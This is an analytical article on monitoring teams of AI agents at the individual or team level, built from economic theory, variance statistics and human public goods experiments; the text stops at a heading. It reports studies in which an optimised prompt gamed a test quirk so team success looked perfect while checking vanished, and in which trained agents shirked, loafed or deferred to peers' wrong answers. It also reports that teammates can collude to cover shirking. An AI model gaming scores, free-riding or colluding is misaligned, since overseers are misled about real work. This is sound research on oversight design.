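# Individual and aggregate monitoring in teams of AI agents: effects on performance, variance and free-riding

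## What it means to monitor a team, and how variance is measured

Monitoring a team of AI agents means recording what the agents do, or what they produce together, so that someone can act on the record. Most of these agents are language-model agents, which are large language models that work over several steps with tools, memory or messages to other agents. Whoever runs the team must decide how finely to measure it. That decision can affect how well teams do on average, how much results differ between teams, and how much agents free-ride, which means contributing less than is best for the team because others bear most of the loss. Economists and psychologists studied the same decision in groups of people long before teams of AI agents existed, and most of the direct evidence still comes from people.

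A team of three agents might fix a bug in a billing program. A searcher finds the relevant documentation, a coder writes the patch, and a reviewer runs the tests and reads the patch before it goes out. This is an ordinary arrangement. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks that give agents roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer, and points out that each agent works from its own local context and sees only part of the task. Teams can also be larger. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) paired a lead agent with 2 to 16 workers and directed them to planning, implementation or verification.

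Individual monitoring gives the operator a separate signal of what each agent did or contributed. For the billing team, this could be a record of each agent's searches, opened files and test runs. Aggregate monitoring gives one signal for the whole team, such as whether the patch works, with no breakdown by agent. If the patch fails, the operator can't tell from this signal whether the searcher fetched an outdated manual, the coder misread a good one, or the reviewer approved the patch without running anything. A working patch doesn't show that every agent did its job either, since a careful coder's patches can keep working for months while the reviewer does nothing.

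Some records of individual agents take almost no effort to collect. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to inspecting agent sessions, gives an example with a root agent and two subagents. The dashboard splits the session's 252,468 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) into 127,957 for the root agent and 34,540 and 89,971 for the subagents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft open standard, also specifies a separate entry for each call to an agent, with fields for the agent's name, model and token counts. Measuring how much each agent contributed to the team's work is much harder than counting its tokens.

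### Three choices that get confused

"Individual monitoring" can mean a log that only a manager reads, a scoreboard that the whole team sees, or a score used in training. All three track individual agents, but they differ in who sees the results and what happens afterwards, so it helps to consider these differences separately from whether monitoring is individual or aggregate.

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models aggregate monitoring as a single signal, y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + ε, where eᵢ is the resources that agent i spends and ε is random measurement error, which grows with the size of the team. Individual monitoring would replace this sum with n signals, one per agent, each with its own error.

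The signal may go to an overseer, to the agents themselves, or to both. An overseer, which economists call a "principal", is the person, organisation or supervising agent that receives the signal and can act on it. In part of Ray's model, an AI agent monitors on the overseer's behalf and spends resources to make the signal more precise. Peer feedback is monitoring information shown to the team members, and it can affect their work in different ways. For example, a reviewer who learns that the searcher opened only two pages might check the patch more carefully, or might follow the searcher's example and do less. A language-model agent can see monitoring information only if it is in the text that the model reads. A log that never enters any agent's input cannot change what the agents do during that run, unless someone has told them that the log exists.

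Monitoring schemes also differ in whether the signal is only information or leads to a reward or sanction. In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, an experiment with 182 student volunteers, each player learned what the other three in the group had contributed and could then spend money to punish them. That design combines individual signals, peer feedback and sanctions, so comparing it with a game without any feedback could not show which of the three changed behaviour.

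An operator of AI agents can also use the signal to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, an option with no close human counterpart. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows how much the level of the signal matters when it is used this way. In its two-agent game, an agent can pay to uncover a hidden hazard in its partner's case and post a warning. Malenfant ran an automatic prompt optimiser using a single score for the whole episode. For one model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which agents paid to look fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt exploited a regularity in the test cases, where the most attractive-looking option was always the unsafe one. Success dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that regularity and to zero when he reversed it. An operator who watched only team success on the original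 cases would have wrongly concluded that cooperation had become perfect.

### What effort means for an AI agent

Economists have long argued that individual monitoring reduces shirking, which assumes that effort is a burden to whoever makes it. A person who shirks gains leisure, but an AI agent's gain is less obvious because the operator pays for its tokens. The task can charge the agent for effort, as Malenfant's game does with its fee for looking. An agent can also learn to shirk in training. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that one of two agents trained together often wrote blanks at intermediate steps and left the work to its partner, though it had contributed more before training.

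Token count is the simplest measure of effort, but a poor one. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared models at a default and a high setting of reasoning effort. At the default setting, models that wrote more tended to score somewhat lower (a correlation of −0.35 between the score and the logarithm of output length). On tasks where the shared workspace contained a problem that no agent owned, one model wrote 26% more tokens at high effort than at the default, but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It put the extra work into its own assignment and read less of what the team shared, so it arguably did less as a teammate.

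The number of checks performed is closer to what an operator cares about. Malenfant's examples of checks are verifying a claim, inspecting a plan and flagging a risk. These use tokens, time and computing power, but often benefit another agent. They are easy to count, but a count does not distinguish a thorough check from a trivial one.

A stricter notion is independent reasoning. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) divides an agent's effort into retrieving its peers' conclusions and deriving the answer itself. It defines "cognitive loafing" as doing less derivation than the task requires. A reviewer that only rewords the coder's conclusion is therefore loafing, even though it spends tokens. Detecting this requires reading the reasoning, because an agent can copy a correct answer or reason well and still give a wrong one. In one setting, where two simulated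 peers endorsed a wrong answer, the model's reasoning scored 0.68 for validity but its final answers scored only 0.23 for accuracy, because it had often worked through the problem and then deferred to its peers.

A monitor can also measure how much an agent's step changes what comes after it, which is how *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* identifies lazy agents. A blank message has little influence by this measure, but a confidently wrong one has a great deal, so influence measures contribution only if a separate check shows that the influence was good.

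### The public goods game

Experimenters usually study free-riding with the public goods game, in which each player keeps tokens or puts them in a shared pot that the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Suppose n players each start with E tokens and player i contributes xᵢ. If the experimenter multiplies the pot by r, player i earns

πᵢ = E − xᵢ + (r/n)(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

The contributor's return per token, r/n, is called the marginal per capita return. According to *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, the game is a dilemma when this return is below 1 and the group's total return per token, r, is above 1. A contributor then gets back less than one token for each token contributed, but the group as a whole gains.

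The punishment experiment described above gave each of four players 20 units and used a multiplier of 1.6, so a contributed unit returns 0.4 to its owner and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the free-rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. The free-rider gains 12, but the group's total earnings fall by 12, from 128 to 116. If nobody contributes, each player keeps the original 20.

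Under aggregate monitoring, a player who gave 20 and sees a total of 60 knows that the other three gave 40 between them, but can't tell, for example, whether they gave about 13 each or two gave 20 and the third nothing. Under individual monitoring, the player sees how much each of them gave.

Researchers have used the game with language-model agents with little change. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has agents contribute up to 20 tokens a round to a pot that is multiplied by five, and the contributor gets back 0.5 tokens for each token contributed. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses ten agents and a multiplier of 3, so the return is 0.3, and compares public with anonymous behaviour. Free-riding is more tempting at the lower return, so contribution rates from the two games are not directly comparable. Agents in the second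 game also contribute a share of their accumulated wealth rather than of a fresh allowance, so a group that cooperates fully triples its wealth every round, and small early differences between groups can become very large.

The billing team is partly like this game, in that the reviewer does the work of checking and everyone benefits from the working patch. But contributions in the game add up, whereas on the billing team one skipped test can ruin the whole product, however hard the searcher worked.

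### Two kinds of spread

Within-team variance is how much members of the same team differ from one another. Between-team variance is how much the averages or outputs of different teams differ under the same design. Suppose there are two teams of four, and in each team the members contribute 0, 20, 0 and 20. Both teams average 10, so all the variation is within teams. If the same eight contributions were rearranged so that every member of one team contributed 20 and every member of the other contributed 0, the overall average would still be 10, but all the variation would be between teams.

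The intra-team correlation, written ρ, describes how much of the variation lies between teams rather than within them. Medical statisticians use the same quantity when they randomise whole clinics instead of patients. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* defines it as the correlation between two randomly chosen members of one cluster, such as a clinic, which under the usual assumptions equals the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters.

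Let each agent's contribution have variance v, and let every pair of teammates have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For n agents there are n variances of size v and n(n−1) covariances of size ρv. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which gives

variance of the team average = (v/n)[1 + (n−1)ρ].

With four agents (n = 4), each with variance v = 100, the average has a variance of 25 if the agents are independent (ρ = 0). At ρ = 0.5, the four variances contribute 400 and the twelve covariances 600, so the variance of the average is 1,000/16 = 62.5. The expected average does not depend on ρ.

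| ρ | Variance of team average | Standard deviation | Expected within-team variance | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5.0 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 43.75 | 6.6 | 75 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 7.9 | 50 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is n/[1 + (n−1)ρ], a correction from survey statistics that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies to teams of language models. At ρ = 0.5, even a very large team reduces the variance of the average no more than two independent agents would.

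A monitoring design can therefore leave average performance unchanged and still make outcomes much less predictable. Suppose teams average 50 under two designs, team averages are normally distributed, and a team fails if its average drops below 40. About 2% of teams fail when ρ = 0, and about 10% fail when ρ = 0.5. Croson (2001), in *Feedback in Voluntary Contribution Mechanisms*, found that individual feedback in groups of four people left average contributions much the same but made the groups differ more from one another. She noted that such differences are harmful when one team's output is another team's input.

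Correlation can also be negative, as when agents compensate for one another and the reviewer checks more when the coder checks less. The variance of the team average then falls below 25; at ρ = −0.2 it is 10. Team averages become more alike, even though teammates differ widely from one another.

ρ need not be high when all the agents run on the same model, because a habit that every team shares moves the overall average without making the teams differ from one another. ρ rises when teammates have something in common that other teams lack, such as a misleading document or a generous first round. Messages between agents can spread these influences. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured a correlation of 0.51 between agents' answers before the agents communicated and 0.78 after they revised their answers. These figures measure agreement on answers across many questions,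 so they partly reflect the model's general habits and may differ from the correlation in effort.

Measuring between-team variance takes many teams, because each team supplies only one average, however many agents it has. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* ran three games of ten agents for each combination of conditions, which gave only three team averages per combination. With three teams under each of two designs, one observed variance would have to be 19 times the other to pass a standard one-sided test at the 5% level, assuming normal averages. With 15 teams under each design, a ratio of 2.5 is just enough. Ignoring the grouping can also make comparisons of averages look more precise than they are. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that with 100 observations per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of only 0.01, the correct standard errors are about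 1.4 times those that ignore clustering.

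## What economic theory predicts about individual and aggregate signals

The economic case for measuring individuals goes back to Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who tried in 1972 to explain why firms have bosses. They considered work where nobody can tell who produced what, such as two people lifting a crate into a truck. A worker who eases off gets all the benefit of the reduced effort, while everyone who shares the proceeds bears the loss in output. In a team of four that splits its revenue equally, a member who lets output drop by 1 loses 0.25, and the three teammates lose the other 0.75. Every member has the same incentive to ease off, so they all work less than they would jointly prefer.

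Alchian and Demsetz's remedy was a specialist monitor who watches individual members and can change their pay or replace them. To keep monitors honest, they proposed that the monitor receive whatever money remains after the members get their agreed pay, so that careless monitoring lowers the monitor's own income. In *Monitoring in Teams*, Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2008) tested the idea in the laboratory, where people tried team production with no monitor, with a central monitor and with peer monitoring. In *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of this literature, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) object that measuring individuals may be expensive and that many companies belong to outside shareholders who know little about who does what.

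### Why sharing the output cannot produce full effort

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which nobody measures individuals. Suppose each of four agents chooses an effort e at a private cost of e²/2, and each unit of effort adds 1 to the team's output. More effort is worthwhile until its marginal cost, e, reaches 1, so the efficient effort is 1 per agent. This gives an output of 4, total costs of 2 and a surplus of 2. Under equal sharing, each agent receives only 0.25 of each unit it adds, so it stops at an effort of 0.25. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.875. With unequal shares, output is still 1, because an agent with share s chooses effort s and the shares add up to 1.

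No pay rule can deter every agent from trimming its effort if the members' pay must always add up to the output, even a rule that cuts pay sharply when output drops below 4. Border (2004), *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof. In the four-agent example, an agent that trims its effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095 in effort costs, so its pay must drop by at least 0.095 to deter it. Output falls to 3.9 whichever agent trims its effort, so the rule has to cut each agent's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.38 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.1, and a rule that pays out everything the team produces can't cut total pay by more than that.

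Letting money leave the team solves this problem. Border describes a scheme in which each agent receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. With a bonus of 0.6 for an output of at least 4, an agent that does its part gains 0.1 after its effort cost, and an agent that falls short loses the bonus. The bonuses total 2.4, and an outside party, called a "budget-breaker", keeps the remaining 1.6. Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, the budget-breaker doesn't watch anyone. It only has to be entitled to the money that the members don't get. Holmstrom concluded that firms in which ownership is partly separate from labour have an advantage over partnerships.

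So an aggregate signal can support full effort, at least when luck doesn't affect output. But the scheme is fragile. If three agents do nothing, the fourth would need an effort of 4 to earn the bonus, at a cost of 8, so it does nothing either. A group bonus also addresses only hidden effort, and team members can have private information too. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives the example of professional cycling, where a team can spend a day working for a leader who is unwell while another rider is in form to win.

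### When an extra signal is worth having

When output depends partly on luck, a failed patch no longer proves that anybody shirked, and other evidence becomes useful. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes the informativeness principle, which says that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it provides information about what the agent did that the existing signal does not. His example is burglary insurance. If a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglars take, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the full damage, because the size of the loss provides no further information about the precautions.

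A signal can pass this test even if it is very noisy. It can provide information about the agent's action, such as a log of the reviewer's test runs, or about luck that affected the result, such as a record that the documentation site was down that morning. Comparisons between agents are useful for the same reason. If every team struggled that morning, one team's poor result is weaker evidence of shirking. Holmstrom (1982) argues that competition has no value beyond the information it provides.

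By this test, an overseer should usually use individual signals as well as the team total, if they cost nothing to collect. But there are exceptions that matter for teams like the billing team. Fleckinger and colleagues consider two agents whose parts of a job can each succeed or fail. When the parts complement each other, the cheapest pay scheme rewards both agents only if both parts succeed. Because that scheme doesn't depend on whose part failed, Fleckinger and colleagues find that the overseer loses nothing by seeing only the aggregate.

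This result requires only that full effort be a stable outcome, and there may be others. Suppose a patch works with probability 0.64 if the coder and reviewer both work, 0.32 if one does and 0.16 if neither does. Effort costs each agent 1, and each receives a bonus of 4 if the patch works. If the reviewer works, the coder nets 1.56 from working and 1.28 from shirking, so it works. If the reviewer shirks, the coder nets 0.28 from working and 0.64 from shirking, so it shirks too. The outcomes where both work and where both shirk are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

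The overseer could remove the bad equilibrium by paying one of the two agents at least 6.25, enough to make effort worthwhile even if the other shirks. The other then needs only 3.13, because it can expect its partner to work. Better monitoring can also help remove the bad equilibrium. Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021), in *Monitoring Teams*, find that an overseer who wants effort to be the only equilibrium always uses all the monitoring capacity available.

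### How noise changes the best bonus

The informativeness principle doesn't show how much an individual signal is worth. The standard way to put a number on it assumes that pay is linear and that agents dislike risk. Let agent i's signal be eᵢ + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ has variance σ², and let effort cost ceᵢ²/2. The overseer pays a fixed amount plus α per unit of the signal. The agent works until its marginal cost, ceᵢ, equals α, so its effort is α/c. Its pay now varies by luck, with variance α²σ², and an agent with risk aversion r treats this as a loss of rα²σ²/2. The surplus from one agent is the value of its effort, minus the cost of that effort and the cost of the risk:

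α/c − α²/(2c) − rα²σ²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best bonus rate, in agreement with the formula in Holmström's lecture:

α = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

Now suppose the overseer sees only the sum of n such signals and pays every agent α per unit of the sum. An agent's own effort still earns it α per unit, so its effort is still α/c. But it now bears the luck of the whole team, which has variance nσ² if the errors are independent. The best rate becomes

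α = 1/(1 + rcnσ²).

With rcσ² = 0.5 and a team of four, the best bonus rate is 0.67 on individual signals and 0.33 on their sum. The table sets c = 1, so effort equals the bonus rate.

| Arrangement for four agents | Effort per agent | Team surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient effort, no noise | 1 | 2 |
| Equal sharing of output, no noise | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Best bonus on individual signals, with noise | 0.67 | 1.33 |
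| Best bonus on the sum, with noise | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Equal sharing of output, with noise | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Sharing output cuts effort from 1 to 0.25 even when everyone can measure output perfectly. The drop from 0.67 to 0.33 is due to noise, and an outside budget-breaker doesn't prevent it. At a rate of 0.33, the four agents together receive 1.33 for each extra unit of output, which is more than the unit is worth, so the budget-breaker has to fund the bonuses and recover the money through lower fixed pay. With this much noise, the budget-breaker raises the surplus only from 0.625 to 0.67, because the best rate on the sum isn't much higher than an equal share.

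The advantage of individual signals depends on noise accumulating across agents. If the overseer measured the total directly, with a single error of variance σ², the best bonus rate on the total would also be 0.67. If individual contributions were harder to measure than the finished product, as they often are when agents build on one another's work, the best bonus rate would be higher on the total than on individual contributions.

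An individual signal can also measure the wrong thing precisely. Suppose a reviewer's score counts careful and trivial checks equally, only careful checks have value, and doing a quantity q of either kind lowers the reviewer's payoff by q²/2. A bonus rate of α then produces α of each kind. The surplus is α − α², which is largest at a rate of 0.5. The bonus should therefore be weaker for a perfectly accurate measure that the agent can game than for the noisy measure in the table that the agent cannot game. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, which tracked branch managers' sales daily until some of them opened accounts without their customers' knowledge.

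Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider people who divide their time between individual projects and joint work. If the overseer can measure only the individual projects, rewarding them draws attention away from the joint work. When the unmeasured work is essential and the two kinds of work compete for attention, a fixed wage with no bonus is best in their model, even for an agent that doesn't mind risk.

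### Teammates as monitors

Teammates often see more of each other's work than the overseer does, and their reports can replace individual monitoring by the overseer. *Individual accountability in teams* (Marx and Squintani, 2009) models an overseer who sees only the team's output and may not punish anyone without proof of a breach. Output is high only if both of the team's two agents work, and each can spend effort to collect proof that the other shirked. The overseer makes monitoring part of each agent's job. If output is low and an agent brings no proof against its partner, that agent must have either shirked or failed to monitor, and the overseer can punish it for either. Both agents therefore work, output is high, and neither monitors the other. An overseer who monitored the agents directly would have to spend effort on some checks to keep the threat of punishment credible.

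The arrangement depends on agents not covering for one another. Fleckinger and colleagues point out that teammates gain if they all shirk and report that everyone worked, which may be one reason firms hesitate to base pay on peer reviews. How much the overseer can delegate also depends on how the agents' efforts combine. Gershkov and Winter (2015), in *Formal versus Informal Monitoring in Teams*, find that peer monitoring replaces the overseer's monitoring when the agents' efforts complement each other. When one agent's effort can substitute for another's, the overseer's best level of monitoring doesn't depend on what peers see.

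### What teammates can do when the game repeats

Teammates who meet again can respond to what they see without telling the overseer anything. Whether this affects contributions depends on how the game ends. In the four-player public goods game, each player has 20 tokens, and each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If the players are selfish and know that the game lasts ten rounds, nobody contributes in round ten, because a player earns more by keeping a token than by contributing it. Nothing done in round nine can change that, so nobody contributes in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. Theory therefore predicts zero contributions in this finite game, whether players see individual contributions, the total or nothing.

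The prediction changes if another round always follows with some probability δ. Suppose every player contributes 20 as long as everyone else has, and contributes nothing after any shortfall. A free-rider gains 12 once and then loses 12 in every later round, because it earns 20 instead of 32. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least 0.5, so full contribution is stable above that point. A team norm of 5 or 13 tokens is also stable, by the same arithmetic with smaller gains and losses, as is contributing nothing.

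An overseer can benefit from such threats. In the coder and reviewer example, the smallest bonus that makes effort stable in a single round is 3.13. Fleckinger and colleagues describe a model in which agents see each other's effort and can respond to shirking by shirking themselves. In that model, with δ = 0.9, the smallest bonus falls to 2.16 because the agents partly discipline each other.

In a public goods game without noise, seeing only the total works almost as well as seeing each player's contribution. A pot of 60 instead of 80 shows that somebody held back, and the only punishment is to contribute less, which hurts everyone whether or not players know who it was. Economists call monitoring perfect when players observe every past action, and imperfect when they see only a noisy or partial signal of those actions.

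Individual records become more valuable when monitoring is imperfect. Suppose each of four agents accidentally fails to deliver in 5% of rounds. At least one failure occurs in about 19% of rounds, so a team that stopped cooperating after its first bad total would cooperate for only about five rounds on average. A more forgiving team needs to tell free-riding from accidents, and individual records make this easier. Over ten rounds, a particular agent would fail three or more times by accident only about 1% of the time, whereas the whole team would have three or more accidental failures about 32% of the time.

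### How peer feedback can make teams diverge

When several outcomes are stable, two teams with the same members, pay and monitoring can settle on different ones, depending on what each agent expects of the others. In the coder and reviewer example with a bonus of 4, an agent gains from working only if it thinks its partner is at least 56% likely to work. A team whose members initially put that likelihood at 60% settles on effort, while one whose members put it at 50% settles on shirking.

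Peer feedback can turn small chance events into lasting differences of this kind. If a team happens to start generously and its members can see this, they have reason to expect cooperation and to keep contributing. If one member starts by contributing nothing, the others may cut back, and each then sees the others cutting back. Without feedback, agents can't react to one another's first moves, so chance differences between members tend to average out within each team.

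Suppose feedback leads every agent to contribute 20 tokens in half of the teams and nothing in the other half. The expected average is the same as if each agent had tossed a coin between 20 and nothing, but ρ is 1 instead of 0, so with four agents the variance between teams is four times as large. Croson's groups fit this pattern, because under individual feedback their average stayed much the same but they grew further apart.

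The prediction is conditional, however, because variance between teams falls if feedback leads every team to the same outcome, good or bad. The theory of repeated games does not determine which stable outcome a team will reach, so Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) turned to experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in two-player prisoner's dilemmas, where each player saw the other's moves. Cooperation was often low even where theory allowed it, and became common only where it was a good choice for a player unsure whether the partner would cooperate. In their estimates for one set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 had a larger effect on experienced players. It lifted first-round cooperation from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth repeated game, compared with 49% to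 62% among beginners. These data come from pairs with perfect monitoring, so they are weak evidence about larger teams that see only a total.

### Whether the assumptions fit AI agents

All of these models assume that effort makes the agent itself worse off. Holmström warns against taking "effort" literally, since it can mean any service that an agent would rather not provide beyond some base level. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for agents that willingly work up to a limit without a bonus and divide their effort however the overseer prefers. A language-model agent with no stake in its token bill seems closer to this case. Asking it to check carefully may then be enough, unless the task penalizes effort or training has taught the agent to shirk.

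The assumption of risk aversion is harder to defend for AI agents, because there is no obvious reason why one would give up reward to make its score less variable. If r = 0, the best bonus rate is 1 for both individual signals and the sum, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.33 disappears. Even without risk aversion, a measure that agents can game calls for weaker rewards. Noise also still makes training less efficient, because a team score mixes the effect of one agent's behaviour with random variation in the others' results. With four equally noisy agents, it takes about four times as many runs to estimate the effect of a change in one of them as precisely as an individual score would allow.

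The models also assume that agents respond to pay. A deployed agent whose weights are fixed can respond only to what it reads, so a bonus that no prompt mentions has no effect. Rewards do shape behaviour during training, but these rewards are numbers, not money, so the operator can credit all four agents with the full team output at no cost. Each agent then gains 1 for every unit it adds. The drop in effort from 1 to 0.25 caused by sharing therefore needn't occur in a team with one operator. It could return if agents belonged to different companies that divided the revenue and trained their agents to earn as much of it as possible.

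The repeated-game argument assumes that agents remember past rounds and have a stake in future ones. An agent that starts each ticket with an empty context can't reward or punish a teammate for what it did on the last ticket unless the operator supplies a record. An agent with the record might still ignore it, or might imitate its teammates without any strategic calculation, and imitation could also make teams diverge. The argument about variance assumes, too, that teams start out different. Teams built from one model with one prompt may start with nearly the same expectations and all settle on the same outcome, unless, for example, random sampling makes the model's first replies differ.

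## Laboratory games in which people see individual or total contributions

Croson tested Alchian and Demsetz's account of shirking by comparing groups that saw every member's contribution with groups that saw only the total. She recruited 48 students from summer economics classes at the University of Arizona, assigned 24 to each treatment and put them in fixed groups of four. Each player had 25 tokens a round. Each token kept earned the player 2 cents, while each token contributed earned all four members 1 cent each, or 4 cents for the group. The players expected ten rounds, but after the tenth they learned that there was time to start again and play ten more.

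Under total feedback, players learned the other three players' total contribution after each round. Under individual feedback, they saw the three contributions separately, sorted from lowest to highest and without names, so they could not track a particular teammate across rounds. Croson compares total feedback to a fundraising thermometer, which shows only the total, and individual feedback to the back of a theatre programme, which groups donors by the size of their gifts.

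| | First game, total feedback | First game, individual feedback | Restart, total feedback | Restart, individual feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (out of 25) | 10.60 | 11.01 | 7.29 | 10.75 |
| Players contributing nothing | 6% | 31% | 8% | 38% |
| Players contributing everything | 21% | 28% | 10% | 30% |
| Variance between groups, averaged over rounds | 33.1 | 54.9 | 28.0 | 65.7 |

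In the first game, average contributions were almost the same under total and individual feedback, but the distribution of choices was very different. Under total feedback, 73% of choices were partial contributions, compared with 41% under individual feedback. This gap opened during play. In round one, 8% of players in each treatment contributed nothing, but by round ten this had risen to 13% under total feedback and 63% under individual feedback. Counting the players who gave nothing would therefore suggest that individual feedback made free-riding about five times as common, even though output hardly changed.

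Croson found that contributions varied more between groups under individual feedback, but not significantly more within them. Some groups with individual feedback contributed everything until the last few rounds, while others gave very little. She suggests that each group developed its own norm for how much to contribute, as can happen when several outcomes are stable.

### How strong the evidence for divergence is

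Croson found the same average contributions under individual and total feedback only in the first game, although her finding is often shortened to "same average, higher variance". In the restart, contributions fell from 11.54 tokens in the first round to 2.67 in the last under total feedback, and from 13.13 to 7.83 under individual feedback. She reports that the restart averages differ significantly at the 5% level, but the averages over both games combined do not.

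Croson divides the variance of group averages under individual feedback by the variance under total feedback, which gives ratios of 1.56 for the first game (p = 0.046), 1.97 for the restart (p = 0.005) and 1.61 for both together (p = 0.005). These tests are weaker than they look because they treat six groups observed over ten rounds as 60 independent observations. The groups were independent of one another, but ten rounds played by the same four people were not, and they would be especially similar if the group had settled on a norm, as Croson proposes.

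If each group counts as one observation and group averages are normally distributed, the ratio must reach about 5 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. A ratio of 1.6 or more would occur by chance about 31% of the time. When the ratio is calculated separately for each round, it exceeds 5 in only two of the twenty rounds.

The experiment also had too few groups to compare average contributions reliably. The treatments differed by about 3.5 tokens, but if each group stayed at roughly the same level throughout the restart, the variances in the table imply a standard error of about 4 tokens for that difference. Individual feedback could therefore have raised or lowered average contributions by several tokens without producing a statistically reliable difference.

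Chance also produced a gap in the opposite direction in round one, before anybody had received feedback, when the variance was 51 among the groups assigned to total feedback and 28 among those assigned to individual feedback. The total-feedback groups still varied more in round two. The later rounds fit Croson's explanation better, as the variance under individual feedback rose to 73 by round three and the variance under total feedback fell to 14 by round four. Individual feedback had the higher variance in 17 of the 20 rounds, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same twelve groups played every round.

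The variances suggest that teammates' contributions were correlated under individual feedback. The variance of a contribution between 0 and 25 tokens is at most 156, so if players acted independently, the expected variance between the averages of four-player groups would be at most 39. Under individual feedback, this variance averaged 70 from round three to round eight of the first game, which corresponds to an intra-team correlation of at least 0.27. But this estimate is very rough because it comes from only six groups, and the variance under total feedback also exceeded 39 in round one, when no player could have influenced another.

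Some of the published figures are also probably copying errors. In the 1995 working-paper text, the restart variances for total feedback begin with 32.34 and 13.36, the same values as in the last two rounds of the first game. The restart variances for individual feedback begin with 26.17, the same value as in the last round of its first game. These errors don't create the result, because without the first two restart rounds, the average variance under individual feedback is still about 2.4 times that under total feedback.

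Cox and Stoddard (2015), in *Framing and Feedback in Social Dilemmas with Partners and Strangers*, come closest to a replication. They varied whether players saw individual or aggregate results, and whether groups stayed together or changed. They also compared a game in which players contribute to a pot with an equivalent game in which players take from it. Individual feedback led to more free-riding and more full cooperation, especially in groups that stayed together. This supports Croson's finding about extreme choices. Her explanation also predicts the stronger effect in fixed groups, because people who keep changing groups have little chance to develop a group norm. However, free-riders and full contributors can be in the same group, so extreme choices don't necessarily make groups differ from one another.

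A direct test would need many more groups. If individual feedback doubled the variance between groups, an experiment with six groups per treatment would detect this only about one time in six. About 50 groups per treatment would give an 80% chance of detecting it. With two treatments and groups of four, that means around 400 people.

### Average contributions in other experiments

Two earlier experiments also found little effect on averages. One was a 1991 study by Jane Sell and Rick Wilson, which Croson describes. Players in a ten-round game received individual information, aggregate information, or no information until the end. Unlike Croson's players, those given individual information could follow each teammate's contributions over time. Contributions over the ten rounds did not differ significantly between individual and aggregate information. They were higher under individual information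 in the last five rounds, but Croson regards that cutoff as somewhat arbitrary.

The other experiment is Weimann (1994), *Individual Behavior in a Free Riding Experiment*, which showed players their teammates' earnings as well as contributions. Average contributions didn't change. Croson criticises Weimann for then pooling the data from both treatments without comparing their variances. Neither experiment reported how much contributions varied, so neither can confirm or contradict her main result.

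Each experiment has few groups, so a moderate effect on average contributions is easy to miss. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) therefore combines 71 studies of public goods games, covering 122 treatments and 5,565 participants. It compares average contributions across treatments according to what players saw after each round. All the games had fixed groups of more than two players, and none allowed communication.

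After adjustment for the return per contributed token and group size, contributions as a share of what players could give were about 6 percentage points higher in treatments that showed individual choices and about 12 points lower in treatments that showed individual earnings. Nearly all the games had a return below 0.7, and among those the drop with individual earnings was 17 to 18 points. Showing the group total made almost no difference.

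The effect of showing individual choices is less certain than the effect of showing earnings. It is not statistically significant without the control for the return per token, and in games with a return below 0.7 it is significant only at the 10% level when the controls are included. The effect of showing earnings is larger, but only about 13 treatments showed them. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons between experiments, which may differ in ways that the controls miss. The estimates barely change when Fiala and Suetens drop the studies that themselves varied feedback, so they probably aren't explained by a tendency to publish only striking feedback experiments. The data are average contributions, so they can't be used to test whether individual feedback makes groups diverge.

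Sonntag and Zizzo (2019), in *Personal accountability and cooperation in teams*, suggest that Weimann may have got this result because the benefit of showing contributions and the harm of showing earnings cancelled out.

### Why seeing earnings can reduce contributions

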